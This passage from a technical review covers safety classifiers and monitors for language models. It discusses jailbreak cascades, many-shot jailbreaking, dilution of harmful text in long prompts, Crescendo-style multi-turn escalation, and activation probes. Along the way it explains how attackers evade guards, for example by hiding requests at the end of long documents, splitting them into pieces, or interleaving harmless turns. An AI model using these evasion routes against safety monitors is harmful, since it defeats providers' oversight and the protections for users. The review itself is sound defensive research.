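No paid participant found a strategy that got past the cascade of two exchange classifiers and produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A low discovery rate in a bounty programme therefore doesn't show that a well-resourced group couldn't find an attack.

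How much refusals fell depends on which earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the two-classifier system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. These rates are shares of total traffic, so they include any queries that deserved to be refused.

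Most of the compute savings come from cascades and more efficient classifiers. In the text-only cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second, larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. In the final system, a probe on the model's activations replaces the first text classifier and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

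A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of the text-only cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, but a new kind of attack might score below it. The browser defence suggests that a small first stage tends to miss scattered fragments.

Splitting and disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse, because the model has to solve the puzzle as well as answer the question. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. *Blind, Not Weak* similarly found that the model under attack often failed to put a split instruction back together, and in one case argued the opposite of what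 the attacker wanted. The drop in quality is unreliable protection, because some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, as these two scores show, and an attacker can look for one that does little damage. A stronger model may also lose less accuracy on the same puzzle.

### Many examples in one prompt

In many-shot prompting, the request can be in plain words, and the examples before it push the model to comply. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the technique failed completely on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. For harmful requests about topics such as deception and discrimination, success was still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens.

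They measured the effect through the probability *P* that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply after *n* examples. The average of its negative logarithm, which falls as the reply becomes more likely, followed a power law:

−E[log *P*] = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

*C* sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how quickly more examples reduce it, and *K* is the floor below which they cannot reduce it. Suppose a reply has *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. After one example, the right-hand side is 8, and the probability of the reply is about 0.03%. The probability rises to 37% after 64 examples and 61% after 256.

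A defence that only raises *C* increases the number of examples an attacker needs to reach the same probability. In this illustration, doubling *C* quadruples that number, which may be enough to stop the attack if the context window is short. Lowering α toward zero would make extra examples useless. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* and left α almost unchanged. Training on many-shot prompts that ended with correct refusals had the same result. Larger models had larger values of α, presumably because they are better at learning from examples of any kind. The same power law described harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, so a defence that stopped the model learning from its prompt might also damage a useful ability.

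Training worked better in a later study. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some harmless and some many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. This flattened the curve substantially and almost eliminated harmful replies at 48 examples, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. Their training prompts contained up to 65 examples, compared with up to ten in the 2024 experiment, which may explain why the slope changed. On one dataset, some slope remained, and they estimated that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples.

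A provider can also alter the prompt before the model reads it. In one test with 205 examples, Anil and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54% by putting examples of refusals before the prompt. Written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Ackerman and Panickssery removed the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, so an attacker had to imitate them. This alone prevented harmful replies on three of their four datasets at 48 examples.

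Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, offer an explanation for the difference between the 54% and the 2%. They added one fixed example of a refusal to the prompt and varied its position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The last thing the model reads before it answers seems to matter most. The refusal at the end took about 0.05 seconds to process and hardly affected harmless requests. On one test of over-refusal the rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and the largest increase was from 1.6% to 3.2%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report that it cut the success of Crescendo and another multi-turn attack to 0.0% on all four models in their main test, which is surprising enough to need replication.

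Without any defence, many-shot prompting succeeded on HarmBench requests about 10% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 examples. In the same study, Crescendo, which escalates gradually, succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models are old by late 2026 standards, and 256 examples fill only part of a modern context window.

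Text classifiers can miss many-shot attacks, especially long ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested six open guard models on 320 many-shot prompts averaging 26,000 words. Average recall was 73.6%, falling from 93.3% on the shortest prompts to 39.4% on the longest. YuFeng-XGuard had a recall of only 10.6% because the examples in the prompts influenced the guard itself. In 88.1% of cases, it continued the pattern in the prompt or otherwise failed to give a usable verdict. A many-shot attack can evidently work on a guard that is also a language model, although a provider can treat an unusable verdict as a flag.

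When Chen, Wu and Hu cut the same prompts into short pieces and flagged a prompt if any piece looked harmful, all six guards caught every prompt. These prompts were easy to catch this way, because a many-shot prompt is full of harmful examples and almost any piece of it looks harmful. The set also contained no harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the guards could tell a many-shot prompt from a similar but harmless text, such as two hundred abusive posts that a content moderator pastes in for sorting.

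### What length does to a classifier

The simplest failure on long text is truncation. Many small text models accept a fixed number of tokens and ignore the rest. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a guard that compares new text with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. One half of this guard relies on a text encoder that stops at 256 tokens. In one test, the guard had to check an answer against a long passage, which came before the question and answer. The cut-off therefore removed both the question and the answer from 61–66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens, and from every longer input.

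Truncation does not always matter. On long harmful prompts from a content moderation dataset, the truncated encoder still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 76% to 81% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Ronchetti found that this was because the harmful subject was about as recognisable in the first 256 tokens as in the middle or the end. But someone who deliberately places a request at the end of a long document would defeat such an encoder, and an average over ordinary harmful prompts would not reveal this weakness.

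A classifier that accepts the whole text can still lose the harmful part in it. For *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu tested 13 open guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. They took short texts that people had already labelled safe or unsafe, surrounded them with neutral passages from Wikipedia, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The correct label stayed the same throughout. Average recall on the unsafe texts fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, with large differences between models:

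| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

A second experiment separated the effect of length from that of dilution. Chen, Wu and Hu filled the same space with copies of the unsafe text instead of Wikipedia, and recall fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss with Wikipedia filler therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in six of the guards. At the point where the guard decides, the share of attention on the harmful passage was three to five times lower at the greatest length than at the shortest. When they hid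 the filler from the guards, average recall on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

Guards caught harmful text more often at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. The gap was 6.7 percentage points in 256-word prompts and 30.9 points in 16,384-word prompts. At 32,768 words, text at the end lost much of this advantage. A test that always puts the harmful part first or last would overestimate how well a guard works.

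These figures come from an easy version of the problem, in which the harmful text was in one piece and in plain words. The guards also flagged about 17% of the safe texts before any change, far more than a provider could tolerate on live traffic, although many of those texts came from benchmarks that include borderline requests. A threshold that flagged fewer safe texts would presumably lower recall further. Cunningham and colleagues cut their recorded jailbreaks to 20,000 tokens when they compared classifiers, so their comparison doesn't show how their exchange classifiers behave on much longer prompts.

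### Windows, and how large to make them

The usual way to counter dilution is to cut the text into windows, score each one and flag the whole prompt if any window scores above the threshold. A harmful 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word prompt but 20% of a 512-word window. The guard can then detect the passage about as well as in a short text, if the passage falls inside one window.

Overlapping windows reduce the chance of cutting a passage in two. Suppose a prompt of 8,000 words has part A at words 401 to 420, part B at words 601 to 620, and part C at words 5,001 to 5,020. Sixteen windows of 512 words cover the prompt without overlap, but the boundary after word 512 separates A from B. If a new window starts every 256 words instead, the window from word 257 to word 768 contains both, though C is still too far away to share a window with either. With this overlap, any passage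 of up to 257 words fits inside at least one window, but the classifier has to process 31 windows instead of 16, and nearly twice as much text.

No window of 512 words contains both A and C, however much the windows overlap. A window would have to be at least 4,620 words long to hold all three parts, which would then make up only 1.3% of it. A and B make up 7.8% of the 512-word window that holds them. A window long enough to connect distant parts therefore brings back the dilution that windows were supposed to prevent.

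More windows also mean more chances for a false alarm, just as more messages per account do. At 0.1% per window, the 31 overlapping windows would flag about 3% of harmless prompts if errors were independent. Chen, Wu and Hu measured the effect for windows without overlap, averaged over six guards:

| Length of the harmless text | False positives, 64-word windows | 256-word windows | 512-word windows |
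|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

The increase might be larger in practice, because Chen, Wu and Hu removed every filler passage that any of a set of guards flagged as unsafe. Ordinary documents aren't filtered this way, and a novel or a history of a war contains many windows that look alarming on their own.

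Their preferred version chooses a window size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply, and keeps any alarm that the guard raised on the full text. Averaged over all lengths, this raised the F1 score from 64.9% to 82.0%, but also the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. More than half of the test texts were harmful, so the F1 score makes this trade look better than it would be on live traffic. On the longest inputs, the guards had to process almost three times as much text. Chen, Wu and Hu also tried sharpening attention in the parts of the guard's network that respond to harmful passages. This raised the false positive rate less, to 21.9%, but it brought a smaller improvement and works only if the provider can modify the guard.

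None of these tests measures what small windows miss, because the harmful text was never in separate pieces. Ronchetti's passage-checking task comes closer, since the guard could only succeed by comparing an answer with a passage elsewhere in the text. The guard performed near chance when the text encoder scored windows of 256 tokens, and also when a newer encoder read the whole input. But the original encoder was also near chance on inputs short enough for it to read whole, so the main problem was probably that such encoders capture the subject of a text but little of its logic.

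When the parts are as far apart as A and C, a harmful request may be easier to detect in the reply than in the prompt, because the model has to combine the parts to answer. An exchange classifier reads the reply, but it also has to read thousands of words of prompt, so dilution may affect it too. One compromise is to score the reply with only the passages it draws on, which requires a way to find them. None of the studies here tested that.

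## How can a text classifier follow intent through a conversation?

In gradual escalation, a message's meaning often depends on earlier turns. A Crescendo message builds on the model's last reply, so it doesn't have to name its subject. According to Russinovich and colleagues, the model tends to comply because it continues patterns and gives extra weight to recent text, especially its own. A harmless example might start with a question about how people celebrate fortieth birthdays, continue with "tell me more about the third idea" and end with "write that up as a plan for Saturday". The last message doesn't mention a party, so a filter that scores it alone can't detect the subject.

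In manual tests in 2024 on seven chat systems and ten tasks, Crescendo worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, with up to four attempts at each task. In two of those, the model complied but the service's output filter reacted to the reply. An automated version outperformed four older attack methods by 29–61% on GPT-4 and by 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

A defence that works on single messages can fail against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test of circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average, but in this test 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded. The 54.2% figure is approximate because the language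 model that judged success did not always apply the researchers' definition.

### Adding up scores from separate turns

The simplest way to make a filter account for earlier turns is to keep its scores from them. Suppose a filter has to detect surprise parties and scores each turn from 0 to 1 without reading the others. The table shows invented scores for one conversation. The running sum is the total of all scores so far. The decaying sum halves the previous total before adding the new score.

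| Turn | Request | Latest score | Running sum | Decaying sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a room for thirty people | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Word a note that asks its readers to keep a secret | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Fix a spreadsheet formula | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Get a friend across town without saying why | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Translate a paragraph into Spanish | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
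| 6 | Keep thirty people quiet until a door opens | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| | Threshold | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| | Verdict | No flag | Flag at turn 6 | No flag |

Only the running sum flags the party. The decaying sum misses it because of the spreadsheet and translation turns. Without them, that sum would reach 1.0 on the last request and raise a flag.

The running sum has the opposite weakness because it never discounts earlier scores. If a venue manager asks ordinary questions that score 0.1 each, the running sum reaches its threshold at the fifteenth question, while the decaying sum always stays below 0.2. Slower decay doesn't solve the problem, because a decaying sum that keeps 90% of its previous total would flag the party at turn 4 but also the venue manager at question 22.

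The scores also don't account for context, and no rule for adding them can fix that. A request to get a friend across town without explanation should get a higher score after a note about keeping a secret, but the monitor has to read the two together to score it that way.

### Rereading the whole conversation

In cumulative judging, a monitor rereads the conversation so far each time something new arrives. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposed this for tasks split within one session. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, includes 582 harmful tasks for agents, each rewritten as three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks in the same format. The monitor is a prompted language model that reads the growing list of user messages and tool results, but not the agent's replies, and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal.

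Pramod and colleagues turned these lists of requests into full agent runs by using a language model to simulate the agent and its tools. They compared several monitors, each using Gemma 4 26B, at a false positive rate of at most 10% per run. A monitor that read only the agent's current message and rated the action in it had a recall of 78.4%. Their "sequential monitor", which reread the whole run and rated how malicious the tasks were together, reached 95.6%. A third monitor reread the whole run but rated only the current action, and reached 94.3%. The first and third monitors both rated the current action, so most of the improvement seems to come from reading the history.

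Small models can benefit too. Reading the history and rating the tasks together raised the recall of the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from 69.1% to 88.3%. On all nine models tested with both monitors, the sequential monitor ranked harmful runs above harmless ones more reliably than the monitor without history.

Mixing in unrelated requests defeated the decaying sum but had little effect on cumulative judging. When Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, the recall of their Gemma monitors fell by one to five percentage points. A language model can apparently ignore unrelated requests when it reads the surrounding text. The method doesn't help when requests are spread over accounts that the provider can't link, because all the parts must be in the text the model reads.

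The false positive rate is a bigger obstacle. A monitor that flags one harmless run in ten is unusable for automatic blocking, and these monitors often can't be set much stricter. At a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because more than 2% of harmless runs received the highest possible score. (The second attack type was instructions hidden in tool results.)

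Rereading also takes more computation as a conversation grows. If each turn has 300 tokens, a monitor that reads every turn once processes 6,000 tokens over 20 turns and 12,000 over 40. A monitor that starts again after each turn processes 63,000 and 246,000. A provider can avoid much of this repeated work by storing earlier computations, as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier does. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, asking the monitor to reason at length before scoring multiplied Gemma's output by 49 to 80 but improved its ranking only slightly, and it made Qwen3.6 27B slightly worse.

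The sequential monitor responds to what the person seems to want, whether or not the agent provides it. In runs that ended with the agent refusing the first concretely harmful step, the monitor still flagged 82% to 99% of them on nine of the ten models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to decline. A provider looking for people with harmful aims might reasonably count many of them as correct.

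### Guard models and written records

Giving an existing guard model the whole conversation can make it less accurate. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, using F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 when it read the last five turns and 0.42 when it read everything. GPT-5-nano fell from 0.65 to 0.58, Granite Guardian fell slightly and Qwen3Guard stayed the same. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) found that adding the history made Llama Guard 3 worse at judging replies on five of six test sets.

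One likely cause is the dilution that affects long prompts, since a gradual escalation opens with mostly harmless text. What the model is asked to judge probably matters too. A guard model usually checks a message against categories of harmful content, whereas Pramod and colleagues' sequential monitor rates the purpose of all the tasks together. *TRACE* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 with extra instructions to consider how the requests are changing and to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is heading toward harm. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) applies the same idea to picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several images. Its monitor keeps the user's inputs in order and judges their combined meaning before the system generates the next picture.

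The history may be more useful if a model first extracts the relevant parts. In extract-and-evaluate, one call to a language model reads the run and copies out at least five relevant quotations. A second call reads only those quotations and the first user message, and gives a score. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, this had a recall of 93.2% with Gemma, close to the sequential monitor's 95.6%, but only 85.9% with Qwen3.6 27B, compared with the sequential monitor's 95.9%. The method doesn't save computation, because the first call still reads everything, but it lets a human reviewer check the quotations behind a flag.

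Separating the record from the judgement can also introduce bias. Pramod and colleagues tried another two-part monitor, in which the first part passed a summary to the second, and it gave about a quarter of harmless runs the maximum score. They traced most of these errors to the summary, which had primed the second part to find harm. Verbatim quotations are presumably less likely to do this, although a one-sided selection could have the same effect.

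*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that reads the conversation along with the advice it gave the assistant at earlier turns. Possible harm it detected earlier can therefore inform its later judgments, although a false alarm may also persist.

### Combining judgements by formula

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine cumulative judging with an explicit score. Their system needs no training. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5 and decides whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent. In doubtful cases, it also decides whether the latest reply might help someone do harm. The two yes-or-no judgements carry over to the next turn, where they raise the score of the new message:

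*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1) / 4) × *H*

*R* is the rating of the new message, and *H* is the weight of any warnings from the previous turn. The factor in brackets shrinks as *R* rises, so the history matters most when the message looks mild. The model answers normally if *F* is at most 2, answers under safety constraints if it is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses if it is higher. For a message rated 3 with no earlier warnings, *F* is 3 and the model answers under safety constraints. If *H* is 2, *F* is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and the model refuses.

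The system also adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns, so a steady score triggers the penalty as well as a rising one. After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, against two automated multi-turn attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, and with THRD 0.2% to 4.0%. They removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using Llama 3 and one of the attacks:

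| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Rating of the current message only | 33.3% |
| Everything except the judgement of the history | 26.1% |
| Everything except the judgement of the reply | 17.1% |
| Everything except permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Full system | 1.6% |

The rating of the current message prevented, by itself, more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the other judgements prevented most of the rest. Ma and colleagues emphasise another result, that the system first refused over 70% of attacks at the second turn or later, but it is weaker evidence for memory because a message at turn 2 can be suspicious on its own.

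Ma and colleagues also shuffled the history before the monitor read it. Attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama 3. They conclude that the order of turns matters, but the differences are tiny. The monitor seems to rely mostly on which subjects come up, and much less on their order.

THRD takes about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen2.5 and 22 with Llama 3 on one consumer graphics card, mainly because it rereads the history. Its effect on honest users is less clear. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, THRD increased refusals from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen2.5 and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama 3. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it doesn't test the effects of conversation history or permanent refusal. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, permanent refusal would cut short 26% of honest thirty-turn conversations.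 Ma and colleagues accept that the rule may be too conservative for general use.

### Encoding each message once

A smaller, specially trained network can keep a compressed form of the conversation. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, do this in two stages:

1. An encoder with 278 million parameters reads each message separately, up to 256 tokens. It produces a summary of the message, which is a list of 768 numbers, and a similar list for each token.
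2. A second network compares the summaries with one another, taking account of their order and of who wrote each message. It can also look up individual tokens in any message when a summary is too coarse. It then gives the probability that the conversation is an attack.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from the first stage, because the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The detector handles up to 24 messages. Reading them as one text of 6,144 tokens would require about 37.7 million comparisons per layer of the network, while reading them separately requires about 1.6 million. The second stage adds relatively little. Because the encoder processes each message separately, a provider could also store its results and encode only the new message at each turn.

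Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested it on another 14,038. It had a recall of 92.1%, a false positive rate of 2.8% per conversation and an F1 of 0.9394. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, had a recall of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. Hu and colleagues give its F1 as 0.8691, but the recall and precision in the same table work out to 0.84, so the detector's lead in F1 is larger than they report.

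Replacing the second network with a plain average of the summaries lowered recall to 75.6% and raised the false positive rate to 4.6%. An average weakens the evidence from a few suspicious messages in a long conversation, much as unrelated turns weakened the decaying sum.

The false positive rate is still high for a busy service. If 100 conversations in a million were attacks, only about one flag in 300 would be correct, though the classifier might be useful as the first stage of a cascade. It also discards everything before the last 24 messages, or about twelve turns, and cuts off long messages at 256 tokens.

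The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 may make the smaller detector look better than it is. Hu and colleagues generated about 55% of the test attacks but only about 15% of the harmless test conversations. The training set includes some of the same kinds of generated attack as the test set and draws harmless conversations from several of the same collections. They removed test conversations that shared openings or endings with the training data, but this can't remove a generator's stylistic patterns. A detector that had learned those patterns would score better on this test than on attacks written by people. They do not report results by source, which would show whether this happened.

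### Carrying a memory of fixed size

DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built, doesn't keep a summary for each message. It uses a recurrent network, which stores one set of numbers for the whole conversation and revises it at each turn. An encoder first turns the new user message into a list of numbers. The network uses this list and its stored state *h*ₜ₋₁ to propose new values *h̃*ₜ, then mixes old and new:

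*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ × *h̃*ₜ

Each number in the state has its own *z*ₜ, between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the message and the old state. If a stored value is 0.8 and the proposed value is 0.2, a *z*ₜ of 0.1 changes it only to 0.74, while a *z*ₜ of 0.9 changes it to 0.26. The decaying sum halved its old total at every turn, whatever the turn contained, but a recurrent network can learn to keep almost all of its state when someone asks about a spreadsheet and to revise it sharply when the subject becomes relevant again.

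The final classifier reads both the updated state and the encoding of the latest message, which keeps a long harmless history from masking a blatant request. The state holds 2,048 numbers in each of three layers, however long the conversation is, so the computation per turn stays constant. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds per turn, roughly a thousandth of the time THRD needs.

On its own test set of 1,010 conversations, DeepContext had a recall of 83%, a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.84. The best of nine alternatives, which included commercial filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext's precision implies about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Some came from complex requests to call software functions, which the detector apparently mistook for code injection.

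Because the network's memory has a fixed size, it may discard a detail that seems irrelevant at turn 2 and be unable to recover it at turn 9. A monitor that keeps the text can still recover it. The encoder also reads only the user's messages, but in Crescendo much of the revealing content is in the model's replies, and a user message such as "tell me more about the third idea" contains little to encode.

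### Synthetic attacks and honest conversations that deepen

A detector can do well on these tests without following intent if the attacks differ from the harmless conversations in some other way. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test set, the median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four. A network that updates its state at every turn could easily learn to use this difference in length to help separate them.

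*SafeDream* (2026) describes an attempt to remove such clues. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers checked every turn, and GPT-4o rewrote any conversation that one of them flagged. The paper concludes that only the gradual movement toward harm still separates the attacks from the harmless conversations. That conclusion is too strong, because a different system wrote the attacks and its style may differ from GPT-4o's. The check also excludes harmless conversations that contain an alarming turn, which are the ones a monitor is most likely to misclassify.

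Harmless conversations often progress the way an escalating attack does. A pharmacy student may start with how a painkiller works and end with the dose that damages the liver. A security tester may ask how a type of attack works, then whether a client's system is vulnerable to it. Hu and colleagues found signs of this problem when they removed their detector's ability to look up individual tokens. Recall stayed at 90.8%, but the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 5.1%, partly because the detector flagged harmless instructional conversations with a similar structure. Their test set includes 190 harmless discussions of security testing, but they generated these and don't report the error rate on them separately.

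Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between generated and real conversations. They built test sets in which one language model attacked another, and another set that combined human-written attack messages with real harmless chats. They set each detector's threshold so that it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, and measured how many attacks still succeeded. The table gives the results for target models instructed to comply readily. It also includes GPT-4.1, which gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it had no threshold to adjust.

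| Test set | Attacks that got past WildGuard | Attacks that got past Conf-Guard | Attacks that got past GPT-4.1 | Harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated with Gemini models | 13.0% | 12.5% | 72.6% | 0.0% |
| Generated with GPT models | 3.8% | 3.4% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacks by people, real harmless chats | 62.9% | 47.2% | 28.1% | 13.5% |

WildGuard classifies each turn with no memory of earlier ones, yet it stopped most of the generated attacks. Those attacks evidently usually contain at least one exchange that looks harmful on its own, so they are a weak test of whether a detector can follow a conversation. WildGuard missed most of the attacks by humans.

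The GPT-4.1 results suggest that the difference comes from the harmless conversations rather than from people being better attackers. GPT-4.1 caught more of the human attacks than of the generated ones, but it also stopped 13.5% of the real harmless chats and none of the generated ones. Real conversations seem to be more varied and harder to distinguish from attacks, so a detector that must let 95% of them through needs a more lenient threshold. If so, false positive rates measured on generated conversations, as in most of these studies, are probably too low.

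Conf-Guard is mainly a method for choosing that threshold. A provider collects *n* attack conversations and marks the turn at which each first produces a harmful reply. It then chooses the most lenient threshold that would have stopped at least (*n* + 1) × *γ* of them in time, where *γ* is the share of attacks it wants to stop. With 60 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop 58. With fewer than 19 attacks, the only way to meet that target is to stop every conversation at the start. The method guarantees at least a *γ* probability of stopping a new attack in time, provided the attack comes from the same source as the collected ones. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the method met the target in most but not all cases.

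The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the monitor stops, which depends on how well the underlying scores separate them from attacks. At another setting on the set with human attackers, Conf-Guard stopped 12.4% of harmless conversations and still let 23.6% of attacks succeed. To stop 95% of those attacks, a provider would have to stop even more harmless conversations.

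## How do activation monitors combine evidence across tokens and turns?

A text classifier that monitors a conversation has to reprocess text that the deployed model has already processed. A probe avoids this by reading the model's activations. The model produces activations for every token, so a probe can produce hundreds of thousands of scores in a long conversation. The provider needs a rule for combining these scores into one verdict, and a rule that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones.

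### From activations to a score for each token

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe reads this vector at one or more layers. For the token at position *t*, with activation vector *x*ₜ, it computes

*s*ₜ = *w* · *x*ₜ + *b*

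Here *w* is the list of learned weights, the dot stands for the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. The score *s*ₜ can be any number, and the function 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)) converts it into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes 27% and 10 becomes more than 99.99%. Some probes first pass the vector through a small neural network, which lets them respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum can't capture.

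To train a probe, developers run the model on labelled examples, record its activations and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the scores match the labels. Running the probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

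A probe that scores one token at a time can still be sensitive to earlier text, because the model's attention mechanism mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's activation vector. If someone planning the surprise party asks how to "keep thirty people quiet until a door opens", the vector for "quiet" may reflect an earlier request for a note about keeping a secret. The vector can't reflect anything from another session, so activations don't help a provider discover that separate accounts are pooling their answers.

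### Rules for combining the scores

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), compares most of the common rules. In the table, *y*ₜ is the activation vector after it passes through a small neural network, and *q*, *v* and *u* are learned lists of weights.

| Rule | Formula for *n* tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* |
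| Exponential moving average | *E*ₜ = *α* × *s*ₜ + (1 − *α*) × *E*ₜ₋₁, then the largest *E*ₜ |
| Attention weighting | Σ *a*ₜ(*v* · *y*ₜ) / Σ *a*ₜ, where *a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *y*ₜ) |
| Maximum | The largest *s*ₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average of *w* consecutive scores |
| Recurrent state | *h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ × *h̃*ₜ, then *s*ₜ = *u* · *h*ₜ + *b* |

The exponential moving average is the decaying sum from the previous section, applied to tokens instead of turns. Kramár and colleagues credit its use in probes to a 2025 post by Anthropic, where Anthropic also reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the deployed model. With *α* = 0.5, the newest token has half the total weight. Twenty tokens later, its weight is below one millionth, so the average effectively covers a few words at most.

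Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens to count. The weights *q* determine how much a token matters, and *v* determines whether it counts as evidence for or against harm. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. Both sums in the formula are running totals, so the probe can update them with little computation as each token arrives.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the maximum of rolling means to probing. Under this rule, a single odd token can't raise an alarm unless its score is extreme, because its neighbours lower the average.

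The recurrent state works like the memory in DeepContext, but the probe updates it after every token instead of every message.

A monitor that can interrupt a reply compares its latest score with the threshold after every token and acts the first time the score exceeds it. Whether it flags a conversation therefore depends on the highest score reached, whichever rule produced the scores. A long conversation has more opportunities for a false alarm than a short one, even if the rule averages across tokens or carries over evidence from earlier ones.

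### Dilution in a prompt of 900,000 tokens

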